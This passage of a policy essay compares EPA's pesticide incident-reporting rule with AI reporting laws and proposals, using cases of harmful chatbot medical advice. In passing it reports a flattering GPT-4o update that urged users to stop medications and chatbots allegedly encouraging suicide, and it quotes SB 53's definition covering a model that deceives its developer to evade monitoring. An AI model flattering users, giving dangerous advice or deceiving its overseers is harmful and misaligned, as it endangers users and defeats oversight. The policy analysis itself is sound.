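The evidence that bromide caused his illness is about as strong as it can be in a case report. A laboratory test confirmed the exposure, and his symptoms were typical of bromide poisoning, which was once common because people took bromide as a sedative. SENSOR reviewers would readily accept evidence like this.

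The evidence about the advice is much weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation. Bromide is a reasonable substitute for chloride in some cleaning products, and ChatGPT may have meant that. When the doctors asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable, but it doesn't show what he typed, what warnings he saw, or whether he would have found bromide some other way, given how determined he was to avoid chloride.

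### Lawsuits over suicides and medical advice

Lawsuits usually contain more of the conversation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint quotes at length from his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI's own filters flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

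Even if both statements are true, a jury would still have to decide whether he would have lived if the conversations had gone differently. It could conclude from the records that a reply was reckless and still not know what a boy already in distress would have done without it. If the 377 flags are real, they show that a developer can hold detailed warning signs about a user while his parents know nothing.

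Many more families have sued since. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites news reports of seven suits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, and of another over Google's Gemini. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports a suit that a Canadian woman filed in an American court in June. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a survivor who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

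One case closer to ordinary medical advice involves a Chinese woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the schedule is in her chat history, the parents have a much more specific claim than the doctors had in the bromide case. An expert could then compare it with medical guidelines and with the doses she took.

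A legal complaint gives only the plaintiff's account, and many cases end before a court examines the defendant's response. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others. As with the Seresto settlement, the court will not decide whether the product caused the death.

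The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to how often AI advice does harm. Lawyers take cases with a severe injury, a saved conversation and a rich defendant. A man who spends a night vomiting after a chatbot gets a dose wrong has little reason to sue. But a lawsuit can uncover records that nobody could otherwise obtain, as one did with DuPont's PFOA data.

### What incident databases collect and miss

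Two public collections try to cover AI harm of all kinds. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which its editors filter and publish. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically searches news reports worldwide. Both are useful for finding examples of what goes wrong, for instance for a journalist or legislator.

AI incident databases are much less useful for measuring harm from advice. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries are typically news events about any AI system, with a general focus on misuse. One entry, for instance, concerns New Orleans police who used banned facial-recognition software. Users can count roughly how many events of each type made the news, but they can't work out how often a given model gives dangerous advice about insulin.

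The databases also miss most ordinary injuries. They will probably include a suicide followed by a lawsuit, perhaps in several articles, but not a delayed trip to the doctor. Wei and Heim add that entries often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The companies and government agencies that could supply the missing details mostly don't take part.

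Problems can surface faster on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. People soon posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medications, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release. These posts were a signal in the sense used for pesticides, and they led to action much faster than EPA's case against Imprelis did.

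But the fault was easy to notice because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. Dai and colleagues point out that some failures affect only a small group of users and would never become a popular post. If a model gave wrong doses for one uncommon heart drug, the people taking it would be scattered, mostly elderly and unlikely to compare notes online. Some would feel worse and assume their heart condition was the cause.

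### Who sees the conversation and who sees the injury

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who receives the records of AI conversations. When a person uses an app built on somebody else's model, the conversation goes to both the app's developer and the company that runs the model on its servers, though that company's customers often expect it not to read the conversation. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no company has the conversation.

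None of these companies normally learns what happened after a user received advice. A user may come back and write that a rash turned out to be measles, and a company could search for such messages. But the users who suffer most are the least likely to return, because they may be in the hospital or dead.

Doctors, by contrast, see the harm but may not learn that a chatbot's advice led to it. A doctor treating the patient with a bromide level 200 times the normal maximum has to think of asking where he got the idea of taking bromide, and he has to remember and be willing to say. Many patients would be embarrassed to admit that they followed a chatbot's advice over a doctor's. If a patient does mention it, the doctor can ask to see the conversation on the patient's phone, which is easier than finding pesticide residue on a shirt three days later. But if the patient has deleted the conversation,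 or is too confused to unlock the phone, the doctor has only the patient's account of it.

Relatives sometimes have both the conversation record and knowledge of the harm, as Adam Raine's parents did after his death. Pesticide reporting relies on poison centers and state investigators to combine this information, but AI advice has no equivalent system. Experience in hospitals suggests that collecting reports from several kinds of people would help. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which health care providers reported the most new incidents, but patients and families also reported some.

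Chen and colleagues linked chat logs to hospital records on a large scale. They could do so because their chatbot was part of a hospital experiment that an ethics board had approved. Doing the same for an ordinary chatbot would require matching a company's accounts with medical files, and many users would reasonably object to that.

### Replaying a prompt

Someone investigating a chatbot's advice can enter the same messages into the same model as often as necessary without hurting anybody, which is a great advantage over investigating a pesticide.

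Suppose a woman stopped her blood-pressure medicine after a chatbot agreed that she no longer needed it, and then had a stroke. An investigator uses the saved conversation to have the model generate that reply 100 times. The model tells her to stop in 60 of the runs, so the original reply was not a rare one. The investigator then deletes the sentence in which the woman wrote that her readings had been normal for a month, and in another 100 runs the model tells her to stop only five times. That sentence was a large part of what triggered the bad advice, so the developer knows what to fix.

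The test establishes only what caused the reply. To attribute the stroke to the advice, the investigator would also need to know that the woman acted on it, that she would otherwise have kept taking the medicine, and that the medicine would have prevented the stroke.

Chatbots usually pick their words partly by chance, so replaying a conversation once proves very little. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Running each message 50 times would show whether the different advice came from the small difference in wording or from chance.

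Rare failures take many more runs. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, an investigator needs about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

A developer can repeat a question enough times to find a rare failure, but a family doctor who tries it three times and gets sensible answers has learned almost nothing about whether the failure exists. With millions of users, such a rare failure would still happen every day.

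The user's history is harder to reproduce. A chatbot may draw on earlier conversations or a stored profile, so the same question can get a different answer from another person's account. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases, the odds of ChatGPT Health changing its recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the case included family or friends who played down the symptoms. Most changes were toward less urgent care. A replay could therefore wrongly clear the model if it leaves out what a user wrote two weeks earlier about her husband doubting her symptoms.

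The way investigators ask a question can also change the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave several models the same asthma case 25 times as an open-ended question and 25 times as a multiple-choice question. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 open-ended runs but in only four multiple-choice runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 to none. Two Claude models gave the right answer every time in both formats. An investigator who rewrites a patient's message as a multiple-choice question may therefore get different advice from what the patient received.

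Finally, the model that gave the advice may no longer be available. The doctors in the bromide case could not be sure which version of ChatGPT their patient had used. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for only about a week, and somebody who stopped a medicine on its advice might not have fallen ill until after OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI could run that version again if it kept a copy of the model and its hidden instructions, but a doctor, a patient's family or a regulator would need the company's help to do so.

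## AI incident-reporting laws and proposals compared with the pesticide rule

In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI: China and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. These laws set shorter deadlines and carry larger fines than the pesticide rule, but they target catastrophes. None of them would require a company to report that a user was hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice.

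An invented case makes the laws easier to compare. A man with back pain tells a chatbot that he is taking a cold remedy and asks how much acetaminophen, a common painkiller, he can take in a day. The chatbot gives the usual daily maximum without accounting for the acetaminophen in the cold remedy. Four days later he is in the hospital with liver damage, from which he recovers. On March 3 his daughter emails the company the conversation, her town and her phone number. The company built the model, runs the chatbot and earns billions of dollars a year.

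If the pesticide rule covered chatbots, the company would have to report this case. It has heard of the exposure and the injury, and it knows the product, the place and a person to contact. It would have to send the report within about 60 days, even if it suspected that the man's drinking had damaged his liver.

### Three state laws on catastrophic incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

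- Someone gets unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

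The overdose is none of these. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. The law does not define loss of control, but the term would hardly cover a chatbot that answers an ordinary question badly.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Careless medical advice is none of these, so SB 53 would not require a report even if a chatbot gave 10,000 people the same wrong dose and 60 of them died.

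New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word, so the overdose is not reportable in any of the three states. The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced an earlier version, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, although many of its duties begin in 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

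The states differ more on when the deadline starts. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident but does not define discovery. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from the time the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also uses 72 hours and reasonable belief. The reasonable-belief standard is better because a company cannot postpone the deadline by never finishing its investigation. However, it still sets a higher threshold for reporting than the pesticide rule. If somebody steals a model's weights and a person is later hurt, the developer has to report the injury only if it has reason to believe that the theft led to it, whereas a pesticide company must report even if it believes that its product was not to blame.

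In all three states, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This requirement does not cover the case of the man with the liver damage either, because it applies only to incidents that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's. A pesticide company would normally be treated as knowing what a contractor who answers its customer complaints knows. If the daughter's email went to such a contractor, an AI company could argue that it discovered nothing until somebody on its safety team read the email.

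The reports can be very short. California's reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require fields for the model version, what the user typed or how badly anyone was hurt. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, whereas a pesticide company must send an update if a victim dies.

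California's portal is already running, and according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, both developers and members of the public can use it to report confidentially. But the state has to review only the developers' reports and can ignore the rest. The daughter could fill in the form, but she would get stuck on the question of why her father's overdose qualifies.

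The public will learn little from these reports. All three states exempt them from public records laws and will instead produce yearly summaries with anonymized totals, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, points out that Californians will not find out which models were involved. EPA's public database has many faults, but it names the products, which allowed Sass and Raichel to determine that imidacloprid accounted for most of the poisonings they counted.

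California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is at most about 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to report.

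New York and Illinois have improved on California in other ways. Both charge large developers the cost of running the program, which should help the states avoid the staff shortages that left thousands of reports out of EPA's database in the 1990s. New York also makes clear that a developer can still argue that somebody or something else caused the harm. EPA made a similar promise so that pesticide companies would not treat a report as a confession.

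Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The incident-reporting requirement is in another section, so an auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for identifying incidents without checking whether it reported the ones it found.

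### California's count of crisis referrals

A second California law deals much more directly with harm to users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which are systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and talks with them about their troubles could well be covered, though the definition is open to interpretation.

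Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. From July 1, 2027, they must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols. The office posts the data online.

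The law does not let operators add anything else to these reports. If a user died after a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged him, the operator would count any referral it had issued but would not mention the death. If the chatbot had missed the warning signs and issued no referral, the conversation would not appear in the count. The acetaminophen case would not appear either, because the man was not suicidal.

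The report also leaves out the number of users, so readers cannot convert the count into a rate. Suppose two operators each report 20,000 referrals, but one has a million users and the other has 20 million. The first has 20 referrals per 1,000 users and the second has one. The difference might mean that the first chatbot attracts more people in distress, that it makes their distress worse, or that its filter catches cases the other one misses. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the reports do not include the results.

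Unlike the three frontier laws, SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Compensation can prompt complaints, as it did when Imprelis killed trees, but only some harms will qualify. The user must show that the operator broke one of the law's rules, and none of them requires dosage advice to be correct.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed more bills on children's use of the internet, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Those bills are meant to protect children and would not help an adult who took too much acetaminophen.

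### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the law most likely to require a report of the overdose. It defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm, including serious harm to one person's health. Wei and Heim find the definition somewhat ambiguous and note that it covers violations of rights as well as threats to safety.

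The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include certain medical devices and software that sorts job applicants. The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death. The first report may be incomplete. Wei and Heim consider this a sensible model for serious AI incidents because the authorities hear quickly and the company still has time to investigate.

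A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 73 would probably not cover the overdose. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but the delay would not affect products outside that category.

The second duty, in Article 55, applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. All these developers must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines. A developer that signs the code has 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health and 10 days to report a death, counted from when it learns or reasonably suspects that its model was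 involved.

If the man lived in France, the company would therefore probably have to report his case by March 18. The definition of a serious incident plainly includes an injury to one person, though the company might object that Article 55 is meant for dangers on a much larger scale, since the Act describes these models as posing "systemic risk". With the conversation in hand, the company would find it hard to deny that there were reasonable grounds to suspect the chatbot of causing the liver damage, even if it doubted that the chatbot had done so.

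Under the code, developers should also look for incidents, for example in news reports and on social media, and tell users how to report incidents. The pesticide rule has no such requirement. The EU can fine a developer that breaks its obligations up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU, like the American states, has no general requirement to publish the reports.

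China's rule on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly regulates what chatbots say. According to Wei and Heim, service providers must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about any "illegal content". Advice to take a wrong dose is dangerous but not normally illegal, so the company would have to accept the daughter's complaint but would not have to report it to the government. It could have to report a chatbot's criticism of the government, even if nobody was injured.

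### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Link to the harm | Deadline | What the public sees | Maximum fine | Is the overdose reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide rule | Registrant | Alleged exposure and alleged harm | None needed | 15 days for a death, about 60 for a hospital case | Online database | $7,500 per offense in 2014 | Yes, if the rule covered chatbots |
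| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Four kinds of critical incident | Needed for three of the four | 15 days | Anonymized yearly totals | $1 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | The same four | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Anonymized yearly totals | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | The same four | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Anonymized yearly totals | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
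| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operator | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Does not apply | Once a year from July 2027 | Data posted online | None set, but injured users can sue | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of the most powerful models | Serious incident, including serious harm to one person | Reasonable suspicion | 15 days, or 10 for a death, under the code | No general publication | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Probably, if it happened in the EU |
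| China's 2023 rule | Service provider | Illegal content | No harm needed | Promptly | No general publication | Set by other laws | No |

None of these rules routinely requires the usage figures needed to calculate an incident rate. EPA can demand sales figures for particular products, but none of the AI laws requires developers to report how many people use a model or how many ask it about medicines, although developers could easily count both.

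The deadlines in New York and Illinois are shorter than EPA's, but they apply to events that should almost never happen. A regulator can reasonably require a company to report a stolen model within three days. Describing thousands of ordinary injuries that quickly would be much harder, which is why EPA allowed more time when pesticide companies complained.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not created a similar national duty. Two bills from 2024, one from Senators Warner and Tillis and one from Representative Ross, would have set up or explored voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under White House memoranda from the same year, government contractors were to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, but Wei and Heim read this as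 mostly about security. None of these measures would have required a company to report the overdose.

All three state laws provide for state agencies to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict, and a developer could then comply with that rule instead of the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report. These provisions concern catastrophic risk, so a federal law of this kind could still leave harm from everyday advice uncovered.

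### Mandatory reports for severe events, voluntary reports for the rest

Gailmard and colleagues propose two tiers of reporting. At first, the government would require reports only of "narrowly defined, high-severity adverse events". Developers would have to submit these because they know most about how their models fail. Users and companies that build on the models could report less severe harms voluntarily. Starting narrowly is meant to keep low-priority reports from overwhelming an agency before it has the staff and procedures to handle them. Gailmard and colleagues note that the federal AI Safety Institute had a budget of just $10 million in 2024.

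The list of reportable events could grow later. As a precedent, Gailmard and colleagues cite the FDA's Sentinel program for monitoring medicines, which began with a few kinds of event and expanded as its systems matured. They also mention California's data breach law, which the state amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data. They suggest expiry dates or regular reviews so that an outdated definition does not stay in force by default.

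The proposal does not clearly place the overdose in a tier. Its examples of severe events are safety-critical failures, malicious behavior by a model and security breaches. Liver damage from a wrong dose could count as a safety-critical failure, but a legislature could also write a definition that excludes it, as three legislatures have. The daughter could still send a voluntary report.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025 by a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom, made a similar recommendation. It favored mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a limited set of harms. In SB 53's findings, the legislature praises the group's "sound principles", and the law lets both developers and the public submit reports. Gailmard and colleagues designed the voluntary channel to catch milder harms that the mandatory one leaves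 out, but California's does not cover those harms because SB 53 uses the same narrow definition of an incident for both channels.

Gailmard and colleagues would also use existing reporting systems where possible. Reports of AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA, and reports of AI failures in aircraft would go to the aviation safety system. This avoids duplication and sends reports to people who understand the subject. But a general-purpose chatbot gives advice on subjects as different as medicines, divorce and wiring, and no existing agency is responsible for all of them.

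In their comparison of 11 existing reporting systems, eight give the public access to the data, and several give some people who file reports protection from lawsuits. The state AI laws differ on both features. They keep the reports confidential, which reduces the risk that somebody will use them in court but also stops outside researchers from analyzing them.

### Reports from many kinds of people

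Gailmard and colleagues concentrate on which events to report. Wei and Heim focus more on who reports them, and think AI may need as wide a range of reporters as pesticides have, because AI's uses and supply chains could be at least as complicated.

Smaller sources can add both reports and details to an incident database. A study of birds and other animals hitting aircraft estimated that 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that had come from someone else. In the overdose case, a report from any one source would be incomplete, because the company has the conversation, the hospital has the blood tests and the daughter knows what her father took.

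Many different people can report incidents on the same form. The Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of everything from chemical spills to railroad accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. In 2024, Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed something similar for AI. Their hybrid scheme combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, so it would have an obvious place for the daughter's report, which SB 53 does not. Government, industry and nonprofit groups would all use the same reporting standard, and the shared fields would make it easier for an investigator to match the daughter's report with the company's.

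Wei and Heim also warn that companies exploit vague or badly written definitions. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The same research, cited by Wei and Heim, found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. If that explanation is right, a reporting duty can prevent harm even when nobody does much with the reports.

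Definitions can also be too broad. Wei and Heim want thresholds that capture new hazards without producing too many reports to handle, but they do not settle on one for AI. They suggest several methods, such as listing types of incident or setting thresholds by outcome, and call for more research on which would work.

### Aviation's voluntary system

Many commentators would rather model AI incident reporting on aviation's system. Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA rather than to the FAA, which regulates them. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting.

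The system's great strength is collecting near misses, events that could have done harm but did not. These are far more common than injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If a pharmacist had noticed the acetaminophen in the cold remedy and stopped the man in time, the developer could have learned the same thing about its chatbot without anyone being hurt. The pesticide rule would capture very few near misses, because in practice it mostly covers cases where someone alleges actual harm.

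The Federal Railroad Administration set up a program for close calls similar to the FAA's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 American railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no labor unions, which help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programs.

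The incentives are also different for users. A pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection for her license. The man with liver damage has no license to protect, so immunity gives him no reason to report. A pilot also usually knows when she has nearly hit another plane, while someone who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad. ASRS seems a better model for reports from engineers at AI companies who notice a dangerous flaw and are afraid to mention it.

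AI companies already share some information voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in detail. Because the agreement concerns national security and public safety threats such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, it would not cover the overdose.

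Wei and Heim argue more broadly that a system designed for learning rarely works well for holding companies to account. People report their own mistakes more freely if nobody will punish them, but accountability sometimes requires punishment. A government that wants both may need two systems, one run by a regulator and one by an agency that cannot impose fines. The pesticide rule is mostly the first kind, since companies must report to EPA even though it can use their reports to restrict or cancel a product.

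### Adding up individual experiences

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which reports come from users instead of developers. Anyone who has used an AI system can report an experience that seemed wrong, without proving that it did harm or that it meets a legal definition. The organization that collects the reports looks for patterns in them over time, such as a kind of failure that mostly affects one group of users. One report of a wrong acetaminophen dose might be a misunderstanding, but forty reports about the same chatbot and combination products would be a reason to test how it answers such questions.

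Of all the proposals, this one fits the overdose best, because the daughter could report it without arguing over a definition. It is also the closest to the signal detection that EPA tried with flea treatments. But it relies on people to suspect the chatbot and report it. Most growers with herbicide damage did not report it consistently, even though they could see the curled leaves. A patient whose liver is failing may not know that the advice he followed was wrong.

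## Which features would carry over to AI advice

A legislature that wanted companies to report cases like the acetaminophen overdose could copy large parts of the pesticide rule. Other parts were written for products with labels, and would excuse AI companies from reporting most of the harm. The rule also doesn't require several kinds of information that EPA later had to ask for, such as sales figures and descriptions of how pets died.

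### What a legislature could copy

The most valuable feature is the reporting trigger, which requires an allegation but no proof of cause. It is needed even more for AI than for pesticides, because advice leads to injury only when a person chooses to act on it, and a company could always blame that choice. A developer judging whether its own chatbot caused harm would probably be no stricter than Monsanto was with dicamba.

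The exception for exposures that clearly never happened could stay too. Pesticide companies can rarely prove that an exposure didn't happen, but a chatbot company can search its records for the conversation. If somebody used a script to send it 5,000 invented complaints, it could discard the ones its records disprove. It would have to be careful with complaints from people who used a relative's account or never logged in, since a missing record would prove little.

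Under EPA's rule, a company is treated as knowing what its employees and agents know, including the contractor who answers complaints. But a user may type "I took that dose and ended up in the hospital" into the same chat that gave the advice, where no human at the company will read it. Because a chatbot is not a person, the company would not legally know about the report. An AI rule should therefore also start the deadline when an automated system flags such a message.

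Companies could respond by switching off the system that flags the messages. To counter this kind of incentive, Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and have not been willfully negligent. Companies would then be less afraid of finding harm, but they would still have no duty to look for it. An AI rule, unlike the pesticide rule, should require a basic search, including a visible way to complain and a filter for messages in which users describe an injury. Companies already run filters for self-harm, so the extra cost should be modest.

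EPA's severity codes would work for most physical injuries, but an AI rule needs codes for other harms. The pesticide rule has a code for property damage above $5,000, and a similar threshold would suit financial loss, such as savings lost to bad tax advice. Harm to mental health is harder to classify. A man who was convinced for three weeks that his neighbors were spying on him, and then recovered, would fit H-C, the code for pronounced symptoms that pass. But a woman who has slowly stopped seeing her friends might fit only H-E, the catch-all.

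Reporting deadlines should depend on the severity of the harm, as EPA's do, but the longer ones should be shorter than EPA's. Under EPA's slowest schedule, a regulator might not have received a report on the flattering version of GPT-4o until months after OpenAI withdrew it. The duty to update a report could carry over almost unchanged.

### Internal tests

AI companies test their models constantly, and the results may warn a regulator before any user complains. EPA's list of reportable toxicity studies translates surprisingly well:

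| A pesticide study is reportable if it shows harm | An AI test would be reportable if it shows dangerous advice |
|---|---|
| In a different organ | On a different subject, such as insulin as well as antidepressants |
| At a lower dose or after a shorter exposure | After a shorter conversation or a more ordinary question |
| More often | More often |
| In a different species, strain or sex | To a different group of users, or in another language |
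| By a different route into the body | In a different format, such as voice |

Each row uses what the company has already submitted as the baseline. A developer may run thousands of tests a month, and it would not need to report those that only find the usual error rate again.

The pesticide rule also covers serious effects in an unfinished study if, for example, the exposed animals differ from the control group. AI companies often test a new version on a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. If users of the new version described far more injuries, the company would have to report the difference before the trial ended. For a finished short study, EPA allows up to 90 days of analysis before a pesticide company must treat the results as reportable. That is too long for an AI model the company may replace within the quarter, and 30 days would be more sensible.

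Some AI companies might run fewer tests if they had to hand over the bad results. Pesticide companies have less choice, because EPA requires studies before it registers a product, while AI companies don't have to register chatbots. A legislature could require a minimum set of tests on subjects where wrong answers injure people, such as drug doses. EPA's rule on abandoned studies would also help, since a company that stops a test early because it dislikes the results has to explain why.

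### What counts as the product

A pesticide report identifies the product by its registration number, and every container with that number should hold nearly the same mixture. A product name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is much less specific. The answer a user gets depends on the model version, the deployer's hidden instructions, any stored memory of earlier chats, and whether the model can search the web. Two customers using the same pharmacy app on the same afternoon may get different model versions.

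The AI company should attach a build number to every answer that identifies the model, instructions and tools used to produce it. A doctor could copy the number from a patient's phone. EPA's definition of a pesticide is similarly broad, since it includes each ingredient, contaminant and breakdown product as well as the mixture itself.

Several companies may have shaped the AI's answer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes the developer from the deployer, the user and anyone who fine-tunes the model (trains it further for their own purposes), and also considers deployers that lie about which model they run. When a pesticide incident involves several products, each company reports only on its own product. An AI developer and deployer could do the same, but they would need a shared incident number so that one hospital stay isn't counted as two.

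An AI developer should also have to keep a working copy of each retired model, with its instructions, for five years, which is how long former pesticide registrants generally keep reporting. Investigators could then replay a reported conversation.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download them and run them on a private computer, where the maker cannot see how they are used. But the duty would cover only what a company knows, so the maker would not have to report an injury nobody told it about. If a hospital wrote to it about an injury, it would only need to forward the letter. It would also have to submit its own tests. A business that offers the model to customers would be a deployer and would report like any other.

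Providers' reports would still miss injuries caused by advice from models that people run at home, and Ansari treats such use as a limit on what monitoring of commercial providers can cover. Only doctors, poison centers and surveys could find those injuries. The regulator should mention this gap whenever it publishes figures, or open-weight models will look safer than they are.

### The contact condition and the label

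EPA's requirement for a place, a product and a contact would exclude too many reports about AI advice. Location rarely matters, and many people will not want to attach their name to a conversation about psychosis or an abortion. An investigator can learn more from an anonymous complaint that includes the conversation than from a signed one without it. An AI rule should accept reports that include either a person to contact or a conversation that the company can find.

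The exemption for harms that the label warns of would do much more damage. Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. With that notice in place, a loosely worded exemption would cover every wrong answer the chatbot gives. The American Medical Association has argued that a simple disclaimer should not be enough to avoid regulatory review, according to Medical Economics. It also wants developers to be required to report serious incidents.

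The simplest solution is to require a report even when the chatbot warned the user. The company could still mention the warning in its report. If 300 people fell ill after a clear warning, the regulator would want to know that the warning did not work. EPA reasoned the same way about farm workers.

### Usage figures and models that refuse

An AI company should have to report how many people use each version and how many conversations concern subjects such as medicines, debts or divorce. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such base rates among the main limits of incident reporting. OpenAI already has such figures for health. It found that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information and that health accounts for over 5% of all messages, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). But OpenAI chose when to publish those numbers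 and how to define them.

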